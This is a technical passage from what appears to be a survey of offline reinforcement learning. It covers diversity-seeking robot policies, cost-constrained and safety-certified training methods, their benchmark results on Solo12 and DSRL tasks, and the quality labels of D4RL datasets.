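The derivative with respect to ℓ is ℓ[1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³]. It is positive when two policies are too close, zero at ℓ = ℓ₀ and negative beyond that, so the objective peaks at the chosen distance. The resulting reward for policy i in state s is

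β(s) = [1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³] φ(s)·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

where j is its nearest neighbor. In the walking example, policy A's average height is 26.5 cm and policy B's is 23.5 cm, so they are 3 cm apart. With a target of 4 cm, the factor in brackets is 0.58. Policy A earns more for walking tall and policy B for walking low. At 4 cm the factor is zero and the diversity reward disappears. At 5 cm it is −0.95, which pulls the policies back together.

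However, different behaviors can have the same averages. A policy that passes a box on the left half the time and on the right otherwise can have the same average sideways speed as one that always climbs straight over it. Dual-Force would then treat the two policies as identical unless another feature separated them.

### Getting both signals from the logs

Nobody has run the new policies, so both methods have to estimate their occupancies from logged steps. They use density ratios:

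η(s,a) = d_π(s,a)/d_O(s,a)

Here d_O is the occupancy of the log, so the ratio measures how often the new policy would take action a in state s relative to how often that pair appears in the log. Using this ratio avoids the long product of importance weights, because each logged step has a single density ratio. Estimating it also doesn't require the old policy's action probabilities.

The estimation technique belongs to a family called distribution correction estimation (DICE). For a given reward R, the technique looks for the occupancy with the highest average reward after subtracting its divergence from the log. An equivalent problem is to find the value function V that minimizes

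(1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] + log E_log[exp(R(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s))]

where s₀ is a starting state and s′ is the next state. Every term is an average over logged data. The quantity δ = R(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s) measures how much better a step turned out than the value function predicted, and the density ratio is exp(δ) divided by its average over the log. If δ is 1 higher for one step than for another, that step gets about 2.7 times the weight.

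In the walking example, policy A's ratios for the three heights are 0.3, 1.5 and 1.2. Multiplying each logged height by its ratio and averaging the results gives 26.5 cm, the average needed to compute the diversity force.

The same ratios give the constraint violation. Both methods train a classifier c(s) to tell expert states from logged ones. In DOI, this classifier is separate from the one that measures diversity. The ratio c/(1 − c) estimates the expert's ratio, d_E/d_O, which in the example is 2.4 at 25 cm and 0.3 at the other two heights. Averaging η[log η − log(d_E/d_O)] over the logged data gives policy A's divergence of 0.32. The policy is a network that learns to imitate logged actions, giving more weight to steps with high η.

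With real states and actions, this calculation doesn't isolate the divergence in states. Kolev and colleagues' estimate works out to

D(d_π‖d_E) + the policy's average divergence from the log's action choices

They describe it as a relaxation of the original limit, but it is stricter because the second term is never negative. That term also rules out any action that does not appear in the log. DOI has a similar term, which compares the policy's actions with those of a reconstructed expert.

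Unlike Safe OPG, which puts a confidence bound on policy value, neither method puts one on its estimate. The ratios also describe an ideal occupancy that the trained network only approximates. If the robot makes small mistakes and drifts into unfamiliar states, its real divergence from the expert can exceed the estimate.

### Splitting the reward

Each policy has its own Lagrange multiplier, converted to a weight w between 0 and 1. The reward in Dual-Force is

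R(s,a) = (1 − w)·β(s) + w·log[d_E(s)/d_O(s)]

In the walking example, the imitation part is log 2.4 = 0.88 at 25 cm and log 0.3 = −1.20 at the other heights. Like the multiplier in Safe OPG, w rises when the constraint is broken, which favors imitation, and falls when it is met, which favors diversity. The two weights always add up to 1, so the reward can't grow without limit as it could with an unbounded multiplier. Even at w = 0, the policy stays near the logged data because the method still penalizes divergence from that data.

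DOI splits its reward in the same way. In the robot experiments, with limits of 1 and 2, the weights w settled at an intermediate level and the estimated divergence was close to the limit. With a limit of zero, the policies could never satisfy the constraint, so w went to 1. When the limit was too loose, only diversity counted and performance dropped significantly.

These adjustments keep changing the reward during training, which can make the value function unstable. Dual-Force therefore gives the value function and the policy a compact code describing the current reward. A separate network, trained beforehand on random reward functions and some simple hand-made ones, produces these codes. An engineer who stores the codes can later recall policies from earlier in training, so the number of available policies grows as training continues.

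### What a looser limit costs

Both papers tested their methods on Solo12, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints. The DOI walking log contained a million simulated steps. Three quarters came from untrained or barely trained policies, and the rest came from later stages of a program that had been learning to walk in five different ways. The expert walked forward at medium height.

As Vlastelica and colleagues loosened the limit from 0 to 4, the policies differed more from one another. The researchers found policies with different body heights that kept a forward speed comparable to the expert's, and they successfully ran low, medium and high walks on the real robot.

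The loss in performance is much larger on the standard simulated benchmarks. The logs below mix expert runs with either random behavior or records from a policy's early training. Each cell gives the average return (an expert scores about 100), followed by the distance between the policies' average features.

| Robot and log | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, random, 200 expert runs | 107.4 / 1.8 | 103.3 / 6.8 | 2.4 / 7.3 | 0.5 / 15.4 |
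| Walker2d, random, 50 expert runs | 103.2 / 3.3 | 33.6 / 18.3 | 5.1 / 20.2 | 0.8 / 10.5 |
| HalfCheetah, random, 200 expert runs | 68.4 / 5.2 | 50.9 / 9.8 | 15.1 / 29.6 | 2.1 / 10.8 |
| HalfCheetah, early training, 50 expert runs | 45.4 / 3.3 | 42.9 / 2.9 | 37.3 / 6.2 | 8.6 / 13.7 |

In the first row, a limit of 0.5 gave nearly four times the diversity and lowered the return by 4 points. Raising the limit to 1 eliminated almost all the return and added hardly any diversity. With only 50 expert runs, even a limit of 0.5 reduced the return by two thirds. Vlastelica and colleagues suggest that Walker2d, a two-legged walker, has very few stable ways of walking, so small departures from the expert make it fall. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, was less affected, and several of its policies stayed close to expert performance.

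An engineer therefore can't reuse a value of ε on a different robot, or even on the same robot with a different log. A high diversity score also doesn't mean the policies succeed, since they can differ just in how they make the robot fall over.

Kolev and colleagues ran Dual-Force with a limit of 4 for walking. The learned policies formed three clusters, at low, medium and high body heights, and kept the expert's steady movement. The results may look better than an engineer could expect from logs alone, because the paper reports only policies that earned at least half the expert's return. The researchers measured that return by running every policy 30 times in simulation, using a reward hidden from the training method. Their logs also contained a lot of expert data, about 20% of the steps for walking and 47% for obstacle navigation. They compared Dual-Force with an expert imitator but not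 directly with DOI, so the experiments don't measure how much the new diversity force helped.

### Altered obstacles

In the obstacle task, Solo12 starts in front of a box 0.2 meters high and has to reach a point behind it. The expert sometimes climbed over the box and sometimes walked around it on either side. Vlastelica and colleagues trained three DOI policies on these runs and tested them on boxes from 0.1 to 0.6 meters high. For comparison, they trained one policy just to imitate the expert.

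The imitator tended to climb, so it got stuck more often as the boxes got higher. One DOI policy consistently went around the box to the left and reliably reached the target. When the box was 0.6 meters high, a second policy also went around it, but the third stayed in front and tried to climb it. Vlastelica and colleagues conclude that somebody has to select a suitable policy afterwards. They trained these three policies with the weight w fixed at 0.5, so the experiment supports combining diversity with imitation but doesn't test the divergence limit.

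Kolev and colleagues used a limit of 1 in their version. They left the box at 0.2 meters and added fences that partly blocked the left side, the right side or both. Several learned policies outperformed the imitator when one side was fenced, but the best ones only matched it when both sides were, probably because going around the box no longer offered an advantage.

Diverse policies can therefore cope better with a changed environment, if one of them happens to avoid the change and the robot can find out which. Zahavy and colleagues tested this selection step on simulated walkers. They altered the robot or its surroundings, ran each of ten policies ten times, and kept the best one. Under large changes, the best policy earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy trained only for reward, and under small changes it did about as well. Finding it took 100 trial runs, which is acceptable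 if a failed trial leaves the robot standing in front of a box, but not if the robot could fall down a staircase.

### How much an imitation limit protects

Staying close to an expert is a safety constraint only to the extent that the expert was safe, and only in similar conditions. Climbing was reasonable on the 0.2-meter box, but the imitator failed on the higher boxes because it had copied this habit from the expert.

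The limit also applies to an average over all states, so it can allow large increases in the time spent in rare ones. Suppose an expert spends 1% of its time in a risky position, such as balancing on the edge of a box. A divergence limit of 1 would allow a policy to spend up to about 36% of its time there, and a limit of 4 would allow up to about 93%. The stricter quantity that Dual-Force computes would reduce these figures somewhat, but it treats a risky state the same as a harmless one that the expert visited equally rarely.

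Differences among the policies are weak evidence that they are new. The Solo12 logs came from DOMiNiC, a program that had already been training the robot to behave in different ways. The log already contained the low, medium and high walks and the routes around the box. DOI and Dual-Force separated these behaviors and turned them into usable policies, which is an achievement because most of the log comes from nearly random movement. But the policies learn only from logged actions, so in the terms used for the recommenders, their share of new actions is zero by design, apart from whatever the networks produce by interpolating between logged movements.

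### Staying close to the logs instead

*DIDI* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses no expert. It trains a diffusion model on the logs to turn random noise into realistic sequences of states and actions by removing the noise in small steps. A separate network then learns the diverse policies. If this network produces a sequence unlike those in the logs, the diffusion model makes large errors on it, and training penalizes those errors.

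DIDI still uses a classifier to measure diversity, and staying close to the logs includes staying close to their bad behavior. Logged rewards can help with the bad behavior. On nine benchmark datasets, three DIDI policies trained with rewards had average scores between 74.8 and 75.7, compared with 77.6 for the pessimistic method CQL, so diversity lowered scores only slightly in this case.

Much of the diversity was again already in the logs. Liu and colleagues compared DIDI with a simple method that clusters the logged runs and imitates each cluster. On a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, DIDI scored 7.2 for diversity and the clustering method scored 6.8, although the gap was larger on other tasks.

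The researchers also added random obstacles to the pushing tasks and trained the policies further. After five demonstrations with the T-shaped block, DIDI succeeded 82% of the time and a single reward-trained policy succeeded 14% of the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, though. For DIDI, the researchers adjusted only the short code that selects a behavior, but for the single policy they adjusted the whole network, which is much harder to do with five examples.

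Anakewat, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, use logged rewards more directly. They estimate how much better each logged segment is than the usual behavior from the same state, and give better segments more weight in both imitation and diversity. This discourages what they call "diverse failure modes", such as different ways of falling, which can score high on diversity. The robot then practices using the learned policies as building blocks, so the method still requires trials.

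### Requiring a share of the expert's return

Zahavy and colleagues constrain performance instead of imitation. Every policy in their set must earn at least a fraction α of the best policy's return:

V(π) ≥ αV*

The constraint sets a minimum value for each policy separately. One policy is trained purely for reward to estimate V*, and each of the others has a multiplier that shifts weight between reward and diversity. In the main examples α was 0.9, and lowering it produced more diverse policies. With fixed weights, training tended to jump from nearly all diversity to nearly all reward as the weight setting changed.

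A return floor allows behavior that the expert never showed. If the expert had always passed the box on the left, an imitation limit would forbid the right-hand route, while a return floor would accept it as long as it reached the target. Vlastelica and colleagues suggest return constraints because staying close to one expert can be very restrictive. Applying the floor offline would require logged rewards and an estimate of each policy's return. Density ratios can supply this estimate, with the errors already described.

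A policy with a high total return can still be dangerous. It might reach the target quickly by scraping its body along the box, because the gain in speed could outweigh the penalty for contact. *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with DOMiNiC, which divides the reward into three groups. The first rewards reaching the target, the second rewards style, such as facing the target, and the third penalizes jerky movements, large joint forces, tilting, and contact with anything but the feet. Each group has its own required fraction of the best achievable value, so an engineer can demand a high fraction for careful movement and a low one for style. The robot is then free to walk sideways but not to hit the box, a distinction that a single measure of divergence from the expert can't make.

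## Offline reinforcement learning with a cost limit

A cost limit caps harm that is recorded separately from reward. It is especially useful when the logging policy was unsafe, because neither a lower bound on value nor a limit on distance from that policy would stop the learned policy from repeating the same unsafe actions.

### Three requirements at once

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. It is an ordinary Markov decision process with two additions, a cost c(s,a) for each action in each state and a cost limit l. A policy's expected total cost is C(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)]. An offline learner also has to stay near the logged data, because its estimates are unreliable elsewhere. A straightforward version of the problem, which Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) discuss in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is

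maximize V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ l and D(π, π₀) ≤ ξ

where D is a distance from the logging policy and ξ is the largest distance allowed. Xu and colleagues point out that the two constraints can be incompatible when the logs contain unsafe behavior.

Suppose a warehouse robot crosses a busy aisle and then an empty one on every trip, and can drive slowly or fast in each. Driving slowly earns 1 point per aisle. Driving fast earns 2 points in the busy aisle and 3 in the empty one. Driving fast in the busy aisle also has a cost of 1, because the robot passes too close to people. The old policy drove fast in both aisles on 60% of trips and slowly in both on the rest. The new limit is an average cost of 0.2 per trip.

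| Policy | Fast in busy aisle | Fast in empty aisle | Points per trip | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 60% | 60% | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Safest policy within a distance of 0.3 | 30% | 90% | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Copy of the safe trips | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Fast only in the empty aisle | 0% | 100% | 4.0 | 0 |
| Best policy under the cost limit | 20% | 100% | 4.2 | 0.2 |

To meet the cost limit, the robot has to change at least 40% of its decisions in the busy aisle. If the total variation distance in each aisle is limited to 0.3, no policy satisfies both constraints. Raising the distance limit to 0.4 would allow a policy that does, but it would also allow the robot to drive fast in the busy aisle every time, because a distance limit does not distinguish changes that reduce harm from changes that increase it.

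### Treating unseen actions as costly

Constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ), by Xu and colleagues, treats out-of-distribution actions as unsafe instead of using the distance limit. It learns two action-value functions, Q_r for future reward and Q_c for future cost, and has three steps.

The first step inflates the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions. As Q_c learns from the logged costs, an extra training term raises its value for actions that the current policy proposes but the logs lack. CPQ finds these actions with an encoder, a neural network trained to turn logged actions into codes that resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. It treats an action as out-of-distribution if its code is too far from that distribution. The extra term's effect weakens once the estimated cost of these actions reaches 1.5 times the limit.

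The second step removes unsafe actions from the reward estimates:

Q_r(s,a) ← r + γ E[1(Q_c(s′,a′) ≤ l) · Q_r(s′,a′)]

The term 1(·) equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so an action with too high an estimated cost contributes no future reward. In the third step, the policy learns to choose actions that maximize the same product of indicator and reward estimate. Xu and colleagues first tried subtracting the estimated cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, from the reward. That worked badly because the inflated costs also spread to logged actions close to the unfamiliar ones.

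As with reweighting in the clinic, a value of zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume.

In the warehouse, CPQ with accurate estimates would learn to drive slowly in the busy aisle and fast in the empty one. No logged trip did both, but the policy combines the first half of the slow trips with the second half of the fast ones, which researchers call stitching. It earns 4.0 points rather than the possible 4.2 because CPQ applies the limit to each action, so it never uses the small allowance for driving fast near people.

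But suppose there is also a corridor behind the shelves that the robot has never used. CPQ assigns it a cost above the limit, even if the corridor is short and empty. The learned policy therefore takes no new actions, unless the encoder fails to recognize one as unfamiliar. It can still differ greatly from the old policy, because CPQ doesn't penalize preferring actions that are rare in the logs.

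### Copying only the safe trajectories

A simpler approach is to discard every trajectory whose cost exceeds the limit and imitate the rest. In the warehouse, this leaves only the slow trips. The resulting policy is safe but earns 2.0 points, barely half the old policy's score, because the discarded trips included all the records of fast driving in the empty aisle. Xu and colleagues cite this kind of loss as a reason to learn from unsafe trajectories too.

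Imitation has the advantage of not requiring estimates of future costs. Stitching together parts of different logged trajectories does require them, so in practice it outperforms imitation only if it improves the policy more than errors in the estimates worsen it.

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on a large scale. Its benchmark, DSRL, has 38 simulated tasks, each with its own dataset, and more than 75,000 trajectories in total. In some tasks a robot has to move without exceeding a speed limit, in others it has to avoid hazards on the way to a goal, and nine tasks involve driving in traffic. To produce the logs, the researchers trained safe reinforcement learning programs under many cost limits, then thinned out similar trajectories so that the logs would cover a wide range of rewards and costs.

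The tests covered two imitation methods, one that copies all trajectories and one that copies only safe ones. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a sequence model that predicts the next action from the recent history and a requested total reward and cost. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag are Q-learning methods that stay near the logged actions and use a Lagrange multiplier to penalize cost. COptiDICE uses density ratios, as Dual-Force does.

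Each cell below gives the average reward, followed by the average cost. Rewards are scaled so that 0 matches the worst logged trajectory and 1 matches the best. Costs are divided by the limit, so a value above 1 breaks the constraint.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium (21 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 driving tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy all trajectories | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
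| Copy safe trajectories | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

Copying safe trajectories was the only approach that kept average cost under the limit in all three groups. CDT got considerably more reward, and its average cost was close to the limit. But it exceeded the limit on 15 of the 29 non-driving tasks, compared with 6 for copying safe trajectories.

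CPQ's results varied widely between tasks. On one task, in which a simulated car has to press buttons, its cost was 12.5 times the limit. On the driving tasks its cost was almost zero, but its reward was lower than that of the worst logged trajectory. Liu and colleagues attribute this variation to errors in estimating cost. A small bias in the value estimates rarely matters in ordinary offline learning, but with a cost limit, an estimate slightly below the threshold removes the penalty, and one slightly above it can rule out useful actions.

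Stitching could in principle have achieved higher reward than imitation, but in 2023 none of the Q-learning methods reliably did so while staying within the cost limit. The averages cover three cost limits and three training runs per task, so an average below 1 does not mean that every run was safe.

### When the old policy breaks the limit

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, return to penalizing distance from the logging policy. They train a diffusion model to imitate the logs, because such models can represent several ways of acting in the same state. A simpler policy then learns from estimates of reward and cost, with a penalty for diverging from the diffusion model. Only the simpler policy runs on the robot, so it selects actions quickly.

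The method handles conflicts between reward and cost at each training step. It computes one gradient that improves reward and another that also penalizes cost. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, it averages them. Otherwise, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, then averages the results. A small enough step in the resulting direction does not make either objective worse. Guo and colleagues report that their method consistently met the cost limits on DSRL robot tasks and earned high rewards without separate tuning for each task.

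Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. If the divergence between the old and new policies is at most ε in both directions, the new policy's cost satisfies

C(π) ≤ C(π₀) + (c_max + γA)√(2ε) / (1 − γ)²

where c_max is the highest cost of a single step and A measures how much worse the old policy's actions are than the new policy's, by the new policy's cost estimates. With a maximum cost of 1, a discount factor of 0.99, A equal to zero and a divergence of 0.01, the added term is about 1,414. No policy's total cost can exceed 100 in that setting. The divergence would have to be below 0.00005 for the bound to rule anything out.

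Guo and colleagues interpret the bound as a guarantee that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one, but the bound allows the new policy to be less safe. The bound also starts from the old policy's cost, which is 0.6 in the warehouse. The limit there is 0.2, so a perfect copy of the old policy would satisfy the bound but exceed the limit.

### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, September 2026) presents a method for sorting safe trajectories from unsafe ones without knowing the cost of each. Someone compares pairs of short clips and picks the safer one in each pair. Someone also checks 200 complete trajectories and records only whether each exceeded the cost limit.

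A neural network learns from the comparisons to score individual states. The method averages these scores over each trajectory, keeps the trajectories whose average is above a threshold and trains a policy to imitate them. It uses the 200 checked trajectories to set the threshold, aiming for at most a quarter of the kept trajectories to be unsafe.

The strictest threshold keeps the top 15% of trajectories, which should include about 30 of the 200 checked ones. The method certifies this threshold only if at most 4 of those 30 are unsafe. If slightly more than a quarter of the selection were unsafe, the chance of finding 4 or fewer would be just under 10%, while the chance of finding 5 or fewer would be well above 10%. The method then tries looser thresholds in order and stops at the first failure. If the strictest threshold fails, it issues no certificate and returns a cautious selection with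 a warning.

The procedure has at most a 10% probability of certifying a selection that breaks the one-quarter limit, but more than 10% of the certificates it issues can be wrong. On Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot, it issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated trials, and all of those certificates were wrong. Haroon and Fleming recommend reading each certificate alongside an estimate of how often the procedure would issue one for that dataset.

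The method's policies met the cost limit on 12 of 15 DSRL tasks, the same number as policies trained on all the truly safe trajectories. Only 4 tasks received a certificate. CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE, which had the cost of every step, met the limit on 5, 4 and 2 tasks respectively. The table shows reward and cost on five of the tasks, the first three of which received certificates.

| Task (cost limit) | Copy everything | Copy all safe trajectories | Certified curation |
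|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (20) | 2,596 / 106 | 2,170 / 3 | 2,124 / 3 |
| PointGoal1 (25) | 17.5 / 36.9 | 10.4 / 12.6 | 7.2 / 8.7 |
| CarGoal1 (25) | 15.6 / 22.4 | 10.1 / 9.0 | 8.5 / 7.9 |
| Swimmer (20) | 120 / 92 | 119 / 37 | 116 / 59 |
| PointCircle2 (25) | 42.0 / 158.8 | 36.8 / 44.2 | 35.8 / 87.2 |

On HalfCheetah, the method removed nearly all the cost while losing less than a fifth of the reward. On CarGoal1, copying all the logged data already met the cost limit, so the selection was unnecessary, and it almost halved the reward.

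The certificate describes the training data, not the policy. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy's cost was nearly three times the limit. Even training only on safe trajectories did not produce a safe policy there, because of imitation errors. This also failed on PointCircle2, where the procedure correctly issued no certificate.

A certified selection can also serve as training data for another method. CDT had exceeded the limit by nearly 50% on both certified navigation tasks, and requesting a lower cost did not fix this. When Haroon and Fleming retrained it on certified selections from all four tasks, it met the limit in all 36 runs. However, the selections contain only what the old policies did, so this approach cannot introduce new actions.

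In one experiment that bears on the argument for stitching, they gave more weight to individual actions that looked safe, instead of keeping or discarding whole trajectories. Even with exact costs in place of learned scores, this led to costs of 235 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Ant, against a limit of 20. They explain that avoiding harm often takes a sequence of actions, which reweighting breaks up. Stitching works in the warehouse because the two aisles are independent. It would be riskier if the robot had to start braking in one aisle to turn safely in the next. The result does not rule out stitching in general, since five of eleven versions of the reweighting method met the limit on PointGoal1.

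### Judging danger state by state

A limit on average cost does not distinguish harm the robot could have avoided from harm it could not. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (November 2026), Keswani, Kumar and colleagues introduce FOCAL, a method based instead on whether the robot can still avoid harm from its current state.

FOCAL gives every harmless state a hazard of −1 and every state with a cost a hazard of 25. It then estimates the worst hazard the robot will meet later if it behaves as safely as possible:

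V_h(s) = min over policies of max over future steps of h(sₜ)

A state is feasible if this value is zero or less, which means some policy can avoid all further harm. Shielding classifies states in a similar way, but it needs a map and a list of unsafe states, whereas FOCAL estimates the hazard from logged costs. FOCAL includes only actions similar to those in the logs, because otherwise the lowest hazard estimate would often be for an action the robot had never tried.

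Training moves the policy away from the logged action, toward higher estimated reward in feasible states and toward lower estimated hazard in the others. A penalty on the squared distance from the logged action keeps both moves small.

When the robot runs, the policy generates 16 candidate actions, discards those with a positive estimated hazard and picks the one with the best estimated reward. If none passes, it picks the least hazardous. Near danger, it draws candidates from a narrower range of typical actions. On a task where a car has to reach a goal, this adjustment gave a cost of 0.80 times the limit, while three fixed ranges gave costs between 1.36 and 1.63 times the limit.

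Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL on 26 DSRL tasks, with cost limits half the lowest used in the 2023 comparison. Only FOCAL and FISOR, an earlier method that estimates hazard in the same way, kept average cost within the limit on every task. The cells again show reward and cost.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium (9 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.61 / 3.65 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 |
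| CPQ | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 |
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

FOCAL earned clearly more reward than FISOR in the first two groups and about the same in driving, where it used more of the cost allowance. It also computed actions about twelve times faster on a walking task, because FISOR's diffusion policy needs many steps to produce each action. The comparison does not include copying only safe trajectories, which had been the safest approach in 2023.

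Some runs exceed the limit even when the average cost is below it. On one navigation task, FOCAL's three training runs had an average cost of 0.65 times the limit and a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs cannot be negative, one run must have had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that FOCAL sometimes classifies unsafe actions as safe and offers no guarantee for individual states. These errors depend on how well the logs cover situations close to harm, which a careful logging policy would rarely have entered.

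### Separating helpful departures from harmful ones

CPQ rejects every unfamiliar action, and FOCAL permits only small departures. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Penalization* that penalizing all unfamiliar actions also suppresses some that would improve the policy. Their May 2026 method, DOSER, tries to distinguish these from unfamiliar actions that would not. It maximizes reward without a cost limit, so its results are evidence about novelty and performance but not about safety.

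DOSER first checks whether an action is out of distribution. It trains one diffusion model on the logged actions and another on the logged states. To test an action, it adds random noise to the action and has the action model remove the noise in a single step. As in DIDI, a large error marks an action as unfamiliar. The cutoff is a percentile of the errors on the logged actions. When Wang and colleagues disturbed logged actions with moderate noise, the test flagged 58% of them, rising to 97% with twice as much noise.

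A separate model then predicts the state s′ to which the unfamiliar action would lead. For comparison, DOSER draws ten familiar actions, takes the one with the highest estimated value and predicts its next state, s′_fam. The unfamiliar action is helpful if

error(s′) ≤ τ and V(s′) ≥ V(s′_fam)

where error(s′) is the state model's reconstruction error and τ is its cutoff. In words, the action has to lead to a familiar state that is at least as valuable as the one the familiar action would reach. An action that fails either test is harmful.

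During training, DOSER pushes the value of a harmful action toward the lowest possible return. It pulls the value of a helpful one toward

0.9 × [Q(s, a_fam) + V(s′) − V(s′_fam)]

where a_fam is the best familiar action. Suppose that action is worth 10. If the unfamiliar action leads to a state worth 2 more, its target is 10.8 and the policy will come to prefer it. If the next state is worth only 0.5 more, the target is 9.45 and the policy will keep the familiar action. The factor of 0.9 therefore demands a clear predicted improvement, at least when values are positive.

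Wang and colleagues evaluated DOSER on standard simulated locomotion tasks, where an expert scores about 100. On nine datasets, it averaged 93.2, compared with 77.6 for the pessimistic method CQL and 93.0 for A2PR, the best of the other methods. On six more datasets, collected with either expert or random policies, it averaged 64.9, compared with 62.7 for the next best method. Its advantage was largest on some of the random datasets. With random data from the one-legged Hopper robot, it scored 31.2 and the next best method scored 20.4, but with random data from the two-legged Walker2d, nearly every method, including DOSER, learned very little.

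Most of this performance comes from detecting unfamiliar actions accurately. A version that penalized all such actions averaged 91.6 on the nine datasets. Removing the penalty for helpful ones raised the average to 92.1, and rewarding them raised it to 93.2. The largest improvement on a single dataset was 4.2 points, for HalfCheetah with logs from a policy's training history.

The researchers also counted the learned policy's helpful and harmful unfamiliar actions on three HalfCheetah datasets. Helpful actions greatly outnumbered harmful ones with "medium" logs, which come from a partly trained policy, and with "medium-replay" logs, which record that policy's training. With "medium-expert" logs, which add expert behavior, the two were about equally common. Wang and colleagues explain that expert logs cover a narrow range of good behavior, so a policy leaves that range more often and has less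 to gain by doing so. This fits the MovieLens results, in which changing a poor recommender usually helped and changing a good one usually did not.

The comparison is not entirely fair because the cutoffs differed. Wang and colleagues set them at the 99th percentile for the medium and medium-replay logs, so about 1% of logged actions and states counted as unfamiliar. For the medium-expert logs they used the 80th percentile, so about 20% of logged states counted as unfamiliar. Any action leading to an unfamiliar state automatically counted as harmful, so the stricter cutoff would lower the share of helpful actions even if the logs were equally good.

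The labels are also predictions. DOSER labels an action helpful if its own models predict a good result, and nobody ran the individual actions to check. The rise in overall scores is better evidence that the labels are useful, and that rise depends on the model that predicts the next state. When Wang and colleagues gave that model only a tenth or a fifth of its usual training, the policies got worse. With the medium-replay logs, they could be worse than policies trained to avoid all unfamiliar actions.

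In the warehouse, DOSER could allow the unused corridor that CPQ rules out, because it leads to a familiar place sooner. It could do so even if people often stood in the corridor, because its rule evaluates only the state the robot reaches. Harm along the way does not count unless it lowers the value of that state. An engineer could add a third condition, that the action's estimated cost stay below the limit. But the logs contain no costs for the corridor, and inaccurate cost estimates were already the main weakness of the Q-learning methods on DSRL.

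## Comparing results across data-quality regimes

The DOSER and MovieLens results both suggest that departing from the logging policy helps more when that policy is poor. But the poor policy in the DOSER study was a partly trained robot policy, while the one in the MovieLens study was a recommender that preferred films its users would dislike. Comparing such results requires knowing exactly what each experimenter changed in the logs.

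### Temperatures and random shares

In Kiyohara and colleagues' MovieLens simulation, the logging policy picks each film with probability proportional to its odds of success raised to the power β. Suppose one film succeeds 30% of the time and another 20%. At β = 8, the policy picks the first film about 75 times as often as the second. At β = 24, the ratio is about 400,000, and at β = −24 the policy favors the second film just as strongly. The sign of β therefore determines whether the logs are good, and its size determines how random they are. Raising β from 0 to 24 improves the logs but also removes most of their variety. Comparing −24 with 24 comes closer to isolating quality, because both policies are nearly deterministic.

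The Wiki10-31K experiment instead varied how often the logging policy picked a random label. Cutting the random share from 80% to 20% also improves the logs but reduces their variety, because every label other than the classifier's guess appears a quarter as often. Unlike a negative β, this method did not produce logs worse than random choice.

### The D4RL labels

Many robot studies use logs from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark built from simulated tasks. The labels on its locomotion logs describe the policy that generated the data. The sizes below are for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot.

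| Label | Source of the data | Logged steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | An untrained policy | 1,000,000 |
| Medium | A policy whose training stopped early | 1,000,000 |
| Medium-replay | Everything recorded while training the medium policy | 101,000 |
| Medium-expert | Equal parts medium and expert data | 2,000,000 |

Scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert:

score = 100 × (return − random return)/(expert return − random return)

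Datasets with different quality labels can differ in several ways at once. Medium-replay data is more varied than medium data, but it has a lower average return and there is only a tenth as much of it. The labels are also imprecise. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes the medium policy as about a third as good as the expert, while *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) describes it as about half as good. The 2023 paper also lists 202,000 steps for HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, twice the original number, so two studies can use different logs under the same label.

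A dataset can also contain much better behavior than its average return indicates. In the 2023 paper's figures for Hopper, the medium-replay runs have an average return of 467, but the best one has a return of 3,193, about 90% of the expert's average. A method that can pick out such runs has much better data to learn from.

Fu and colleagues found that offline methods matched the logging policy on expert data and beat it on weaker data. On the medium-expert logs, most methods did only about as well as on the medium logs, even though half the data came from an expert. Averaging results across all the dataset types would hide this difficulty with mixed data.

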